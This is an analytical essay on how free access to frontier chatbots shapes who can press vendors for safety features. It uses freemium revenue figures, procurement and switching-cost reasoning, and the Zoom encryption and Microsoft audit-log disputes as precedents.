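# Free access to frontier AI models and its effect on safety norms and on who can demand safety

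## How free tiers work and where a buyer's power comes from

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. The public mostly uses these models through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Each has a free tier, a version that anyone can use without paying, usually with limits on use or a cheaper model. People on a free tier accept standard terms of service without negotiating, and the company chooses which model they get and how it behaves.

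This matters for safety because, in many industries, paying customers help hold suppliers to a standard. An airline, for example, can refuse an aircraft until the manufacturer fixes a fault. The equivalent for an AI customer is to demand safety properties, which are features of a model or service that limit harm, such as refusals of dangerous requests, referral of people in crisis to help, audit logs, data protection or age checks. A customer has oversight leverage when it can make a vendor change one of these because the vendor would lose something by refusing. Free access for more than a billion people may weaken that leverage, or it may replace it with a different and perhaps stronger kind of pressure. The effect depends largely on who pays for the free product and what a vendor loses when a user leaves.

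### Freemium and the number of people who pay

Freemium is a business model in which a company gives away a basic product and earns money from the minority of users who upgrade. File storage and music streaming companies used it long before chatbots existed. The free version works as a trial, and its limits give heavy users a reason to pay. ChatGPT has several paid plans. The cheapest, Go, costs $8 a month in the US, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Plus costs $20 and Pro costs $200 (Fortune, 2026). Organisations can buy an enterprise plan, which comes with a contract, administrator controls and its own data terms.

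The features included in paid plans change quickly. In December 2026, OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* listed Dots, AI agents that take on continuing tasks such as watching household bills, for Plus and the plans above it. The free tier has also become more generous. OpenAI lifted the cap on free text chats on 10 August, according to *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗* (2026), from the Chinese technology blog 数码速览. Companies also have ways to fund free use besides subscriptions. OpenAI sells advertising, and Meta plans to pay for its free agent, Muse, by taking a cut of transactions, according to a Platformer report, *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

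OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users above 1.2 billion. The last separate count of consumer subscribers dates from February, when OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) reported more than 50 million, along with more than 9 million paying business users and more than 900 million weekly users. In December the company announced over 100 million paying subscribers. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, notes that the new total includes business subscriptions and February's 50 million did not, so the apparent doubling is partly a change in what OpenAI counts. Adding February's consumer and business figures gives about 59 million, which would put the growth nearer 70 percent. On the December numbers, roughly one weekly user in twelve pays, and some 1.1 billion people do not.

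That share is up from about 5 percent in July 2025, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Projects 220 Million Paying ChatGPT Users* (2025), which also reported an OpenAI projection of 8.5 percent by 2030. The December share is already close to that projection, although business seats may make the two look closer than they are. Not every subscriber pays $20, either. Muppidi reported in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that the company expected a large shift towards the cheaper plan, which carries advertising.

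Revenue is far more concentrated than use. Tom's Guide's *People want to use a lot of AI*, citing an insider who spoke to the Financial Times, attributed around 70 percent of OpenAI's revenue to the roughly 5 percent of users with paid accounts. By the summer of 2026, business clients brought in 40 percent of revenue, and the company's finance chief expected that to reach half by the end of the year, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. The two shares come from different times and may overlap, so they can't be added together. Still, paid users and business clients are the customers whose departure would show up first in OpenAI's accounts.

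### How an organisation obtains safety when it buys

Procurement is the formal process by which an organisation chooses, vets and contracts for what it buys. Suppose a hospital wants a chatbot to draft discharge letters. Before talking to any vendor, it writes down its requirements, such as keeping patient records out of model training and logging every query. Staff then run a few hundred old cases through each candidate and count the errors, and a vendor whose product fails can fix it or lose the sale. The contract makes the vendor's promises binding, and it requires notice before the model changes and compensation if the vendor breaks a term. It also gives the hospital, or an examiner it appoints, the right to audit the vendor's compliance. The contract ends on a known date, when the hospital can switch to another vendor.

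All the others depend on the last of these, because a vendor has little reason to accept an audit if it knows the hospital will sign anyway.

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, treat procurement as a form of governance. They define market governance mechanisms as tools and processes that align financial incentives with desired social or economic outcomes, and they examine four. Insurance distributes risk, auditing uncovers information, and due diligence steers investors' capital. Procurement does what they call protocolisation, meaning that buyers' requirements can become standards for a whole market. Such mechanisms are attractive because a vendor that ignores them loses money without any regulator having to act.

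Their formula for the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment helps to show why a buyer would pay for safety at all:

RAV = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here E(X) is the average return the buyer expects, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return (how widely the outcome may vary), and λ is the buyer's aversion to risk. In an invented example, a hospital expects a chatbot to save it $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of $600,000 and a λ of 1. The chatbot is then worth $400,000 a year to the hospital. If query logs and strict data terms halve the standard deviation, the value rises to $700,000. The hospital should therefore be willing to pay up to $300,000 a year more for the safer product, and a vendor that refuses to supply it may lose the sale to a competitor. Vendors do respond to this kind of pressure. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI providers have offered unlimited indemnities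 (promises to cover a customer's legal losses) to keep up their sales.

The same formula has an important limit, because E(X), as Tomei and colleagues say, covers the buyer's private returns and leaves out harm to others unless somebody deliberately includes it. A hospital will pay to protect patient records because it would be liable for a leak, but it has no comparable reason to pay for better crisis referral for a teenager who uses the free version at home. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that markets alone can protect society. Their case study for procurement is NASA's Apollo programme, where one enormous customer could write the specification, which few chatbot buyers and no free users can do.

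### Exit, voice and the cost of switching

When a firm's product gets worse, people can leave or they can complain to the management, some authority or the public. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When customers leave, the firm loses revenue but isn't told what went wrong. Customers who complain can explain the problem, but complaining takes effort, and managers can ignore them unless they fear what may follow. Hirschman also observed that easy exit can weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they are the firm's best critics. One of Hirschman's main examples was the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly while their more demanding customers switched to lorries.

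A procurement contract gives an organisation a channel for complaints, and at renewal the organisation can back those complaints by threatening to spend its money elsewhere. The credibility of that threat depends on switching costs, which are the money, effort and disruption involved in changing suppliers.

A hypothetical firm with 400 staff pays $120,000 a year for a chatbot whose vendor won't provide audit logs. A rival provides them at the same price, and the firm values them at $50,000 a year. Switching would cost $180,000: $60,000 to retrain staff (three hours each at $50 an hour), $90,000 to reconnect internal systems and $30,000 for a new security review. The logs would take 3.6 years to make up for that. If the firm plans only two years ahead, it would spend $180,000 to gain $100,000. The vendor can do the same calculation, so the firm can't credibly threaten to leave. This state,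 caused by high switching costs, is called lock-in.

At its first purchase, the firm would have had to train staff, connect systems and review security whichever vendor it picked, so those costs did not affect its choice and it could decide based on the logs. A buyer's leverage is therefore usually greatest before it signs its first contract.

Free tiers can reduce that early leverage through bottom-up adoption, in which a tool spreads among individuals in an organisation before the organisation has approved or bought it. Suppose the 400 staff have already used one vendor's free version for a year. Only the rival's product, which comes with the logs, now requires the $60,000 of retraining. On a one-year contract the logs are worth $50,000, so the firm does better to choose the familiar product without them, and it has become partly locked in to a vendor it has never paid. On a two-year contract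 the logs are worth $100,000, so the firm still does better to choose the rival and keeps some of its leverage.

Some evidence suggests that such habits form. TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that, six months after signing up, users send about 50 percent more messages a day and use ChatGPT for nearly twice as many kinds of work. If OpenAI measured only users who stayed, these figures would overstate how much a typical newcomer's use grows. OpenAI wrote in February that teams "start with individual productivity" and then move quickly to deployment across departments. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) also found that people use consumer plans for work tasks, including health-related documentation, which was one of the fastest-growing. Consumer plans include paid ones such as Plus, so this is not purely a free-tier effect.

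Switching to a competitor's free chatbot costs an individual little money and takes a minute, although the user may leave behind saved conversations and a familiar way of working. An individual's threat to leave is still weak, because the vendor loses little when one user goes.

### What a vendor loses when a user leaves

OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported at the end of August that advertising had reached an annualised run rate of $1 billion, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, with more than 1 billion weekly users. Dividing one by the other gives:

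$1 billion ÷ 1 billion users ≈ $1 per user per year

A Plus subscription brings in $240 a year ($20 × 12). By this measure, losing one Plus subscriber costs the vendor as much revenue as losing 240 average users.

The $1 is only a rough average. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) states that ads appear only on the Free and Go plans, and in August they ran in only some countries. If half of all weekly users saw ads, the average for those users would be $2. Geography affects the figure more. The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* reported that almost 90 percent of users live outside the United States and Canada, and that the social network Pinterest earns $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere. If ChatGPT's advertising followed the same ratio and a tenth of its users were in North America, it would earn about $8 per user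 there and 22 cents per user elsewhere. Subscription prices also vary by country. Go costs $8 a month in the United States ($96 a year) and, according to The Decoder, about $5 a month in India.

Free users bring a vendor more than advertising revenue. Some will subscribe later. If a free user had a 5 percent chance of taking Plus for a year, that chance would be worth $12, twelve times the advertising revenue. The vendor can also use data from conversations to improve the product, and employers are more likely to buy a product their staff already use. Investors consider the size of the audience too. OpenAI announced its 900 million users and a $730 billion valuation in the same post, which works out to about $811 per user. That figure far overstates the value of a free user, because it includes the value of the business contracts and everything else the company has. But the vendor has to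 pay for the computing power behind every answer. A free user who asks a great deal and never subscribes may cost more than the advertisements earn, and the vendor would then save money if that person left.

Even after these corrections, a single free user has no bargaining power, because no vendor will redesign a safety property to keep one, whether the true figure is 22 cents or $12. A single Plus subscriber has little more. Users have more power when many leave together, but perhaps less than one might expect. If a million average free users left, the vendor would lose $1 million a year in advertising, a thousandth of the August run rate, and less than 0.1 percent of its weekly audience of 1.2 billion. Losing a million Plus subscribers would cost it $240 million a year. Losing one organisation with 10,000 seats at the Plus price would cost it $2.4 million, more than losing the million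 free users. The organisation can leave with one decision, while the million free users would have to find one another and act within the same few weeks.

A million free users can make news by leaving, which a procurement office usually cannot. Their departure may unsettle advertisers, investors and employees in ways that revenue per user does not capture. Vendors also compete for the largest number of users. CTV News reported that OpenAI had expected to reach a billion users earlier in 2026 but met stronger competition from rivals. Free users can switch to those rivals, and their choices affect a user count that the company cares about.

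### Three claims about free access, and a rival

The first claim is that free access weakens buyers. Most users bring in too little revenue to have bargaining power, and organisations often start negotiating after their staff have already formed habits. Tomei and colleagues describe uncertainty about risk as a major barrier to enterprise adoption of AI. That uncertainty gives cautious buyers leverage, because the vendor has to resolve it to make the sale. When employees adopt a chatbot on their own, the vendor reaches the workplace without having done so. Customers with near-free deals, such as US federal agencies, may also have little leverage, because they pay almost nothing and so have little revenue to withdraw. However, business clients account for a growing share of OpenAI's revenue, which suggests that organisations as a group may be gaining leverage over the company.

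A second claim is that free access entrenches particular behaviours, including unsafe ones, because users come to expect them. Most people stay with the default model, the one that answers unless the user selects another. If hundreds of millions of them get used to a chatbot that is warm, or quick to answer, or never asks their age, they may come to expect this of chatbots in general, and a vendor that later tightens the behaviour takes away something they are used to. The same mechanism could entrench good behaviour. A vendor that improves the default protects everyone who uses it, including people who would never have asked for the improvement.

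Third, free access may move oversight from institutions to individuals. A person on a free tier has a settings page, but not the lawyers and security staff who would read the data terms for a hospital. Parents decide which controls to switch on, and an employee who pastes a client's file into a personal account has made a data-protection decision for the employer, probably without knowing it. Using AI tools for work without the employer's approval or knowledge is usually called shadow AI.

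The rival claim is that mass free use creates more power over vendors than it removes, partly because it exposes rare faults. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of ten million, a buyer that tests it with 10,000 conversations has about one chance in a thousand of seeing the fault. If 1.2 billion people each hold one conversation a week, the dangerous answer appears about 120 times a week, and some of the people who get it will tell a doctor, a journalist or a lawyer. Reporters and legislators also pay more attention to a product that their readers and voters use at home. And a regulator can order a change for everybody, whereas a procurement officer bargains for one organisation and has no duty to anyone outside it.

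Fairness also supports the rival claim, because a safe chatbot at $240 a year does nothing for people who cannot pay that much. In early 2026 the countries that rose fastest in OpenAI's ranking of messages per person included the Dominican Republic, Haiti and Tanzania, and people over 35 sent a growing share of messages. The ranking shows only relative movement, and Haiti was still 82nd, but both trends suggest that consumer access is spreading beyond rich countries and early adopters.

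*Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release* (Solaiman, 2025) gives reasons for caution about both the benefits of free access and how well it exposes faults. Solaiman, head of global policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, distinguishes a model that is available from one that people can actually use, and argues that a simple interface like ChatGPT's increases both benefit and misuse. One example of misuse is the attacker who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in January 2025 after working on the plan with ChatGPT. Millions of queries a day are also hard to monitor, especially in languages with little training data. People who have only just gained free access may well speak those languages, so a fault could harm them many times before anyone able to act heard of it.

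The claims predict different things about what vendors do under pressure:

| Claim | Evidence that would favour it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Free access weakens buyers | Organisations accept poor terms because their staff already depend on the product, or lose a safety property they once had | Organisations refuse to buy, and the vendor gives way |
| Free access entrenches behaviours | A vendor restores a risky behaviour after users protest at its removal | A vendor makes the default safer and users stay |
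| Free access moves oversight to individuals | A protection works only if each user, parent or employee finds it and switches it on | Employers, schools, courts or regulators secure a protection that applies without any action by the user |
| Mass use creates public power | Free users' experiences lead to press coverage or official action, and then to a change that reaches people who pay nothing | A fault stays in public view for months and the vendor fixes it only for paying customers, or not at all |

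It is often hard to tell which pressure led a vendor to make a change. A vendor may face a lawsuit, a worried enterprise customer and bad press at the same time, and it will seldom admit which of them mattered. The order of events helps, as does whether the vendor gave up revenue or users to make the change. If it did, it probably yielded to pressure, but if it gave up nothing, it may have planned the change anyway. The source of pressure may also differ from one safety property to another. Business customers have strong reasons to bargain over audit logs and data terms, but hardly any to bargain over age checks, where any pressure would have to come from parents, courts and governments.

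## Zoom and Microsoft: security features kept for paying customers

Office software spread through individuals using free versions well before chatbots did. Dropbox, a file-storage service launched in 2008, gave each user a small amount of free space and more for every friend who joined. Employees used it for work because it was easier than emailing large files, and colleagues who received a shared folder opened their own accounts. When Dropbox went public in 2018, it had more than 500 million registered users, about 11 million of whom paid. Slack, a workplace chat service that opened to the public in 2014, similarly spread from team to team. A few engineers could set it up in an afternoon without asking anyone. The free version let a team search only its latest 10,000 messages, which gave busy teams a reason to pay.

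By the time a company's IT department took an interest, much of the company's work could already be in the product. The department would then want administrator controls to set who could share what, audit logs to see who had opened a file, and single sign-on, which gives each employee one company login for all tools. Dropbox and Slack sold these as upgrades. Dropbox kept single sign-on and its fuller audit logs for its more expensive business plans. Slack's cheapest paid plan left out single sign-on through a company's own login system, and only its version for large enterprises had detailed audit logs.

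Zoom, the video-meeting company, told its investors that its model could "turn a single non-paying user into a full enterprise deployment." Rohit Chopra, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, quoted the remark in a statement that the FTC (2020) published with its case against Zoom.

### Why the price of single sign-on matters

With single sign-on, an employee who opens an application goes to a central login service, enters one password and receives a ticket. The application checks the ticket with the service and lets the employee in. The same login then opens the other applications. When someone leaves the company, the administrator closes one account. A small firm without single sign-on has to close the person's account in every application, often working from a spreadsheet. If it forgets one, the former employee, or anyone who has stolen the password, can still log in.

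The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) studied why small firms so rarely use single sign-on. Its *Barriers to Single Sign-On (SSO) Adoption for Small and Medium-Sized Businesses* (2024) found that vendors often sell the feature only in a premium plan, with a higher price per user and a minimum number of users. Some customers call the extra cost the "SSO tax". As a hypothetical example, a firm with 12 staff might pay $10 a month each for an application, or $1,440 a year. If the plan with single sign-on costs $20 per user and requires at least 25 users, the firm pays $6,000 a year, which is $4,560 more, and leaves 13 seats unused.

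The vendor has a sensible commercial reason to include single sign-on only in its expensive plan. It wants to charge large companies more, but it can't see what each customer is willing to pay. Large companies nearly always need single sign-on, because nobody can manage thousands of employees' passwords by hand, so they choose the expensive plan. Small firms take the cheaper plan and go without single sign-on.

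A vendor can use audit logs or encryption to sort its customers in the same way. A customer's protection then depends on its budget, even though a thief may find a small firm an easier target. The vendor also has a reason to keep the cheap plan less safe than it could be, because every protection it adds there gives customers one less reason to upgrade.

### Zoom's growth and its false encryption claims

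Zoom gave away meetings of up to 40 minutes and charged for longer ones. In the summer of 2019 it had more than 600,000 paying customers, most of them small businesses, according to Chopra. As the coronavirus pandemic closed offices and schools, Zoom went from 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020. These figures count attendance rather than individual users. Menn (2020), in *Zoom to strengthen encryption for paying customers*, described the 300 million as the number of times a day someone joined a meeting, so a teacher with five classes in a day counted five times.

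The FTC alleged that Zoom had told customers since at least June 2016 that they could secure their meetings with end-to-end encryption. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The more common transport encryption protects a call as it crosses the internet, but the company running the service has a key and can unscramble it. A dishonest employee, a hacker who broke into the company's servers, or police with a court order could therefore listen in. With end-to-end encryption, only the participants' devices have the keys, so the company can't read the data it passes along. The company can still see which accounts met and when, and the call isn't protected against a participant who records it or spyware on someone's laptop.

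Zoom kept keys on its servers that could have given it access to its customers' meetings. It had also advertised 256-bit keys but used 128-bit ones, which are in principle easier to guess, though the length of a key matters little if the company holds a copy. Zoom had promised to encrypt recorded meetings as soon as they ended, but the FTC also alleged that it left some unencrypted on its servers for up to 60 days. The FTC further alleged that in 2018 Zoom secretly installed software on Mac computers that bypassed a warning in Apple's Safari browser and remained after a user deleted Zoom.

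All these practices began before the free users arrived in 2020. Businesses had been paying for nearly four years for a product whose main security claim was false, and their purchasing procedures had not stopped it. Chopra pointed out that small businesses often have no security staff and rely on what the vendor tells them. *Zoom settles FTC case accusing it of privacy missteps with no fine* (Morris, 2020) reports that the news site The Intercept publicly corrected the claim in March 2020.

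The timing fits the idea that mass use exposes faults, since journalists had far more reason to examine Zoom once their readers depended on it. But specialists had found some of the faults earlier. The privacy group EPIC sent the FTC a detailed complaint in 2019, according to its *In Reversal, Zoom Will Make Enhanced Encryption Available to All Users* (2020). The Mac problem also became public in 2019. Mass use probably made the faults harder for Zoom and the authorities to ignore.

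### School bans and the New York agreements

In the spring of 2020, strangers invaded online classes and public meetings to shout abuse or show pornography, a practice that became known as Zoombombing. New York City's education department banned Zoom from its schools in April, as some school districts have since banned chatbots. The school district in Lumberton, New Jersey, temporarily banned it after individual teachers had signed up and reported problems. Employers now face a similar situation when staff use chatbots without approval.

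New York City lifted its month-old ban on Zoom on 6 May, when the company accepted a one-year contract. *Zoom Unveils New Privacy and Security Features to Address Hacking Issues* (Lieberman, 2020) listed the terms. Participants could not share their screens or rename themselves, and by default they had to wait until the host admitted them. The confidentiality terms met state and federal law on pupils' records and in some respects went further. According to the city's education department, Zoom had not given these terms to schools or individuals who signed up on their own.

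The next day the New York attorney general, Letitia James, announced an agreement that covered all Zoom users nationwide. Zoom promised a company-wide security programme, and hosts with free or school accounts got passwords and waiting rooms by default. Zoom also agreed to stop sharing user data with Facebook and LinkedIn.

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz described the agreement's limits in a commentary. Zoom paid no penalty and admitted nothing. It had already removed the Facebook code from its product, so that part of the agreement required nothing new. Zoom had to keep its encryption in line with industry standards as they developed, but it did not have to introduce end-to-end encryption, despite the false claims.

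Zoom made each agreement with a named counterparty, so it is fairly clear who obtained these changes. The city, a large customer, stopped using Zoom and got better terms before it came back. Those terms applied to its own schools for a year. A family in Ohio using Zoom's free version got nothing from the city's contract, but it did get new default protections from Attorney General James's agreement. Several other state attorneys general were also pressing Zoom in April, so neither the city nor James can take sole credit for the company's willingness to settle.

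### Paid encryption and Zoom's reversal

Zoom then set out to build the encryption it had claimed to have. It bought an encryption start-up, Keybase, and hired outside experts, including Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief. Menn reported that these hires followed security failures that had led some institutions to ban the product. Institutional customers therefore deserve some credit for the new encryption, as do the journalists and researchers who had exposed the old claims as false.

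Zoom published a draft design on 22 May. A week later Stamos told Menn that paying clients and institutions such as schools would get the feature but users of free consumer accounts would not. Eric Yuan, Zoom's chief executive, told investors on 2 June: "Free users, for sure, we don't want to give that." He said this was because the company wanted to work with the FBI and local police when people used Zoom for a bad purpose.

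Americans were then protesting against police violence after a police officer killed George Floyd, and thousands of people objected online. The next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoom’s pledge to work with law enforcement spurs online blowback* (2020), Yuan said the company wanted to protect vulnerable groups, including children, whose abuse people sometimes broadcast over Zoom. The company had only an email address for each free user, which was not enough to identify them. Stamos added that if every meeting had end-to-end encryption, Zoom's safety staff could no longer enter a meeting to deal with abuse while it was happening.

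Zoom also had a commercial reason. Fortune (2020) reported that Yuan told investors the encryption should be part of the offering for business and professional customers. Menn observed that a company struggles to earn money from a sophisticated encryption service it gives away.

Privacy advocates disagreed about the plan. Jon Callas, a technology fellow at the American Civil Liberties Union who had previously sold encryption services, thought it was a reasonable compromise because charging would "get rid of the riff-raff", such as spammers who exploit free accounts. In *Zoom's Commitment to User Security Depends on Whether you Pay It*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2020) called the plan dumb. He argued that drug kingpins and money launderers can afford $20, so the people who would lose protection were protesters, dissidents, human rights workers and journalists. He thought companies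 could charge for premium features, but not for security and privacy.

Callas and Schneier were mostly talking about different offenders. A price deters a spammer who needs hundreds of throwaway accounts, but it hardly deters an organised criminal who needs only one. The child abuse that Yuan mentioned could involve either kind of offender, so the paywall's benefit is hard to estimate, while its harm to dissidents was easier to see.

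On 8 June the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Mozilla Foundation sent Yuan an open letter (EFF, 2020). They wrote that strong security should not be something that "only the wealthy or businesses can afford". They also feared that Zoom's reasoning would help the US government's wider campaign against encryption.

Zoom gave way on 17 June, 15 days after the investor call. In *End-to-End Encryption Update*, Yuan (2020) promised the feature to both free and paid users. Free users would first have to pass a one-time check, such as confirming a phone number by text message. Since this check could address the safety concern, that concern no longer required limiting the feature to paying customers.

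Zoom released the first version of its end-to-end encryption to users in late October. Hosts had to turn it on for each meeting, and people could not then dial in from an ordinary telephone. All other meetings stayed on transport encryption, for which Zoom still had the keys. The concession therefore protected only those free users who knew about the option and chose it.

*Zoom to offer all users full encryption, bending to pressure* (Grant, 2020) attributed the reversal to pressure from members of Congress and the public. About 70,000 people had signed two petitions that week, and Senators Sherrod Brown and Richard Blumenthal had criticised the company over its encryption. The Next Web's *Zoom says it’ll provide end-to-end encryption even for free users now* (2020) credited privacy activists and users. Zoom had publicly planned to reserve the feature for paying customers, so its decision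 to offer it to everyone suggests that it yielded to pressure.

Lost revenue is a less likely explanation. Some paying customers said they had cancelled, but the Los Angeles Times reported that Zoom's shares closed at a record the day after Yuan's remark, up 7.6 percent, on the strength of its earnings. No one documented free users leaving in large numbers either. The petitions had roughly one signature for every 4,300 daily meeting participants. A small, organised campaign on behalf of a very large group seems to have persuaded the company, at a time when reporters and senators were paying attention.

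Other influences are harder to rule out. Yuan said that Zoom had consulted civil liberties groups, child safety advocates, government representatives and its council of corporate security chiefs. The security chiefs had less reason to demand encryption for free users because their own companies would have received it under the original plan. Nobody has published what they advised. Zoom also knew that the FTC was examining its earlier encryption claims. The evidence for crediting the campaigners is the sequence of events and contemporary reporting, without an internal account of the decision to confirm it.

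### The Federal Trade Commission settlement

The FTC announced its settlement with Zoom in November 2020. Zoom had to set up a comprehensive security programme, review new software for flaws and stop misrepresenting its privacy and security practices. An independent assessor would examine the programme every two years for 20 years. Zoom paid nothing, although the FTC noted that each violation of a final order could bring a civil penalty of up to $43,280.

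The FTC commissioners approved the settlement 3–2. The majority argued that hundreds of millions of people used Zoom, often free or on monthly contracts, and needed protection immediately. Seeking more would probably have meant a long court case. Chopra dissented because the settlement gave customers no refunds and no notice that Zoom had deceived them, and because New York had already obtained much of what it contained. He also wanted the FTC to consider releasing businesses from long-term contracts they had signed because of false claims, which would have let them leave Zoom. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, objected that the order dealt with security and did little directly for privacy.

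The FTC deserves credit for the binding security programme, which protects free and paying users alike, but less for the end-to-end encryption. The order stopped Zoom from lying about the encryption, but Zoom had released the feature about two weeks before the settlement, and the order, as the FTC outlines it, does not require the company to offer it. Zoom might have moved more slowly without the inquiry, but no public evidence settles this.

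### Microsoft's audit logs

Zoom had distinguished between paying and non-paying users. At Microsoft, government departments all paid for the same email service but had different protection because they had bought different plans.

When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, Microsoft issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The service admits anyone whose token has a valid signature. By May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators link to the Chinese government, had obtained a signing key from 2016 and could make its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open organisations' mailboxes too. The group read mail at 22 organisations and in the accounts of more than 500 people, including Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, and the US ambassador to China. It took about 60,000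 emails from the State Department alone.

The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June through an alert its security team had written, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, which flagged unusual patterns in a log of mailbox access. Only customers with Microsoft's premium audit service could see that log, and the department had the service through its expensive G5 licence. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), few if any of the other victims had paid for this access. The Board, a panel of government and industry experts, called the intrusion preventable and blamed Microsoft's security culture.

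The Commerce Department did not have the licence, and it learned of the break-in from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then switched on the fuller logging for the department, but this recorded only later activity. Microsoft first told the department that the break-in had happened on 21 June, but records it supplied later moved the date back to 6 June. British victims also lacked the logs, so Britain's cybersecurity centre could not verify Microsoft's account of earlier events. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2023) pointed out that Microsoft was telling customers to search their logs back to April 2021, although those on the cheaper E3 plan could look back only to June 2023 and those on the more expensive E5 plan only to September 2022.

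To benefit from the mailbox log, an organisation had to pay for it and have the skill to analyse it. The Board heard that few organisations analysed the log in any detail, and that smaller ones would have found it difficult. The State Department had three years' experience of writing alerts based on such logs.

The State Department's purchase also protected others. The department's warning led Microsoft to the 21 other affected organisations, none of which had helped pay for the licence. Each buyer weighs only its own losses, as in the formula from Tomei and colleagues, so customers who decide separately will probably buy too little detection in total.

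Microsoft made its first public statement about the intrusion on 11 July. Eight days later, in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*, it promised standard customers detailed email-access logs and more than 30 other types of log that had been available only in the premium service. The standard plan would keep logs for 180 days, up from 90, while the premium service would still offer longer storage and extra analysis tools. A pilot group of federal agencies tried the new logs first, and in early 2024 CISA announced that all agencies using the audit service would get them, whatever licence they held.

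CISA had been asking Microsoft for wider access to logs since before the break-in. Its director, Jen Easterly, said in Microsoft's announcement that the agency and the company had worked on the change for over a year, and Security Magazine's *CISA and Microsoft partner to expand access to logging capabilities* (2023) reported that CISA's teams had spent several years identifying which logs mattered most. CIO Dive attributed the reversal more to lawmakers, who had publicly rebuked Microsoft for charging extra.

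These explanations are compatible. CISA had supplied the list of logs, and the intrusion made it embarrassing to keep charging for them. Government institutions clearly pressed for the change, but it is less clear whether Microsoft responded to them mainly as customers or as public authorities. The government is a big buyer of Microsoft's products and can also hold hearings and write rules. Microsoft credited CISA and its commercial and government customers. It may have been ready to make the change anyway, with the scandal affecting only the timing.

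Free users played no visible part and gained little. Microsoft gave the new logs to government and commercial customers worldwide, so pressure from the US government also benefited companies that had never negotiated with Microsoft. The hackers had also broken into at least 391 personal email accounts in the United States, some of them on Hotmail, but the announcement included no equivalent log for the owners of such accounts.

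In 2024 the Review Board recommended that all cloud companies stop charging extra for security logs. It proposed a minimum standard under which companies would record every access to a customer's business data, including access by the cloud company itself, and let the customer see those records for at least six months at no extra charge.

### CISA's position on charging for single sign-on

CISA takes the same view of single sign-on. In 2023 guidance, CISA and the National Security Agency called it a "table stakes" feature that vendors should include in any plan for businesses of any size. The 2024 study recommended that vendors separate it from premium bundles and relax their minimum user requirements. It also suggested letting small firms pool licences through the contractors who manage their computers.

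Vendors told CISA that the price is justified and that different plans suit different budgets. Single sign-on does take support staff to set up, and CISA found that price isn't the only obstacle. Small firms complained of vague and inaccurate instructions, and many had old software that could not use the feature. Putting every login behind one service also creates an attractive target, as the 2023 breach at the login company Okta showed, although the analysts CISA cites judged that the benefits outweigh the risk. Many offices might therefore leave single sign-on unused even if it were free, but including it would at least mean that a firm with the skill to use it did not have to buy 13 empty seats.

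Vendors can ignore this advice. Federal agencies helped press Microsoft over logs, and a break-in at two government departments strengthened their case. Small firms that overpay for single sign-on, by contrast, buy from many vendors, and few spend enough with any one of them to force a change. Their position is closer to that of free users than the word "customer" suggests. CISA's principle also covers only business plans, which excludes individuals with free accounts.

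### Encryption is easier to check than a model's behaviour

In each of these disputes, the people making demands could say exactly what they wanted. End-to-end encryption has an accepted definition, and a specialist can test a product against it by finding out where the keys are created and who holds them. Zoom published its new design so that outsiders could examine it. A mailbox log either records an access or doesn't. Yet Zoom's false claims lasted for almost four years, which suggests that customers may fail to check a feature even when it can be checked.

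Some safety properties of AI products resemble these security features in that a buyer can check them. For example, a buyer can find out whether an enterprise plan keeps query logs or whether a contract bars the vendor from training on the buyer's data. The Zoom and Microsoft cases are a reasonable guide to how people might win those protections.

The Zoom and Microsoft cases are a poorer guide to what a model says. Suppose a campaign demands that a free chatbot respond well to people who are suicidal. The campaigners must first agree on what a good response is, and psychiatrists may differ. The model may also respond well to one wording and badly to another, or well in English and badly in Tagalog. Nobody can tell from the design whether the model responds well, so they have to test samples of conversations.

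The samples need to be large. If a model fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p conversations without a failure, which is 30,000 for a rate of one in 10,000 and 30 million for one in ten million. The result holds only if the test conversations resemble real ones, and it may no longer apply after the vendor updates the model.

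People also disagree more about what makes a chatbot safer than they did about Zoom's encryption. Encryption protected dissidents and made abuse harder to stop, but both sides knew what the feature did. A chatbot that refuses every question about drug doses may prevent some overdoses but also leave a nurse or a worried parent without an answer. A vendor can gradually make the chatbot stricter or more permissive and describe either change as an improvement. In October 2020, the people who petitioned Zoom could start a free meeting and look for the setting to see whether they had got what they asked for.

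## Personal chatbot accounts at work

An employer can insist on data terms and audit logs for a chatbot only if the employer is the vendor's customer. Staff who use personal accounts for work accept the vendor's consumer terms on their own, much as earlier office workers did with Dropbox and Slack.

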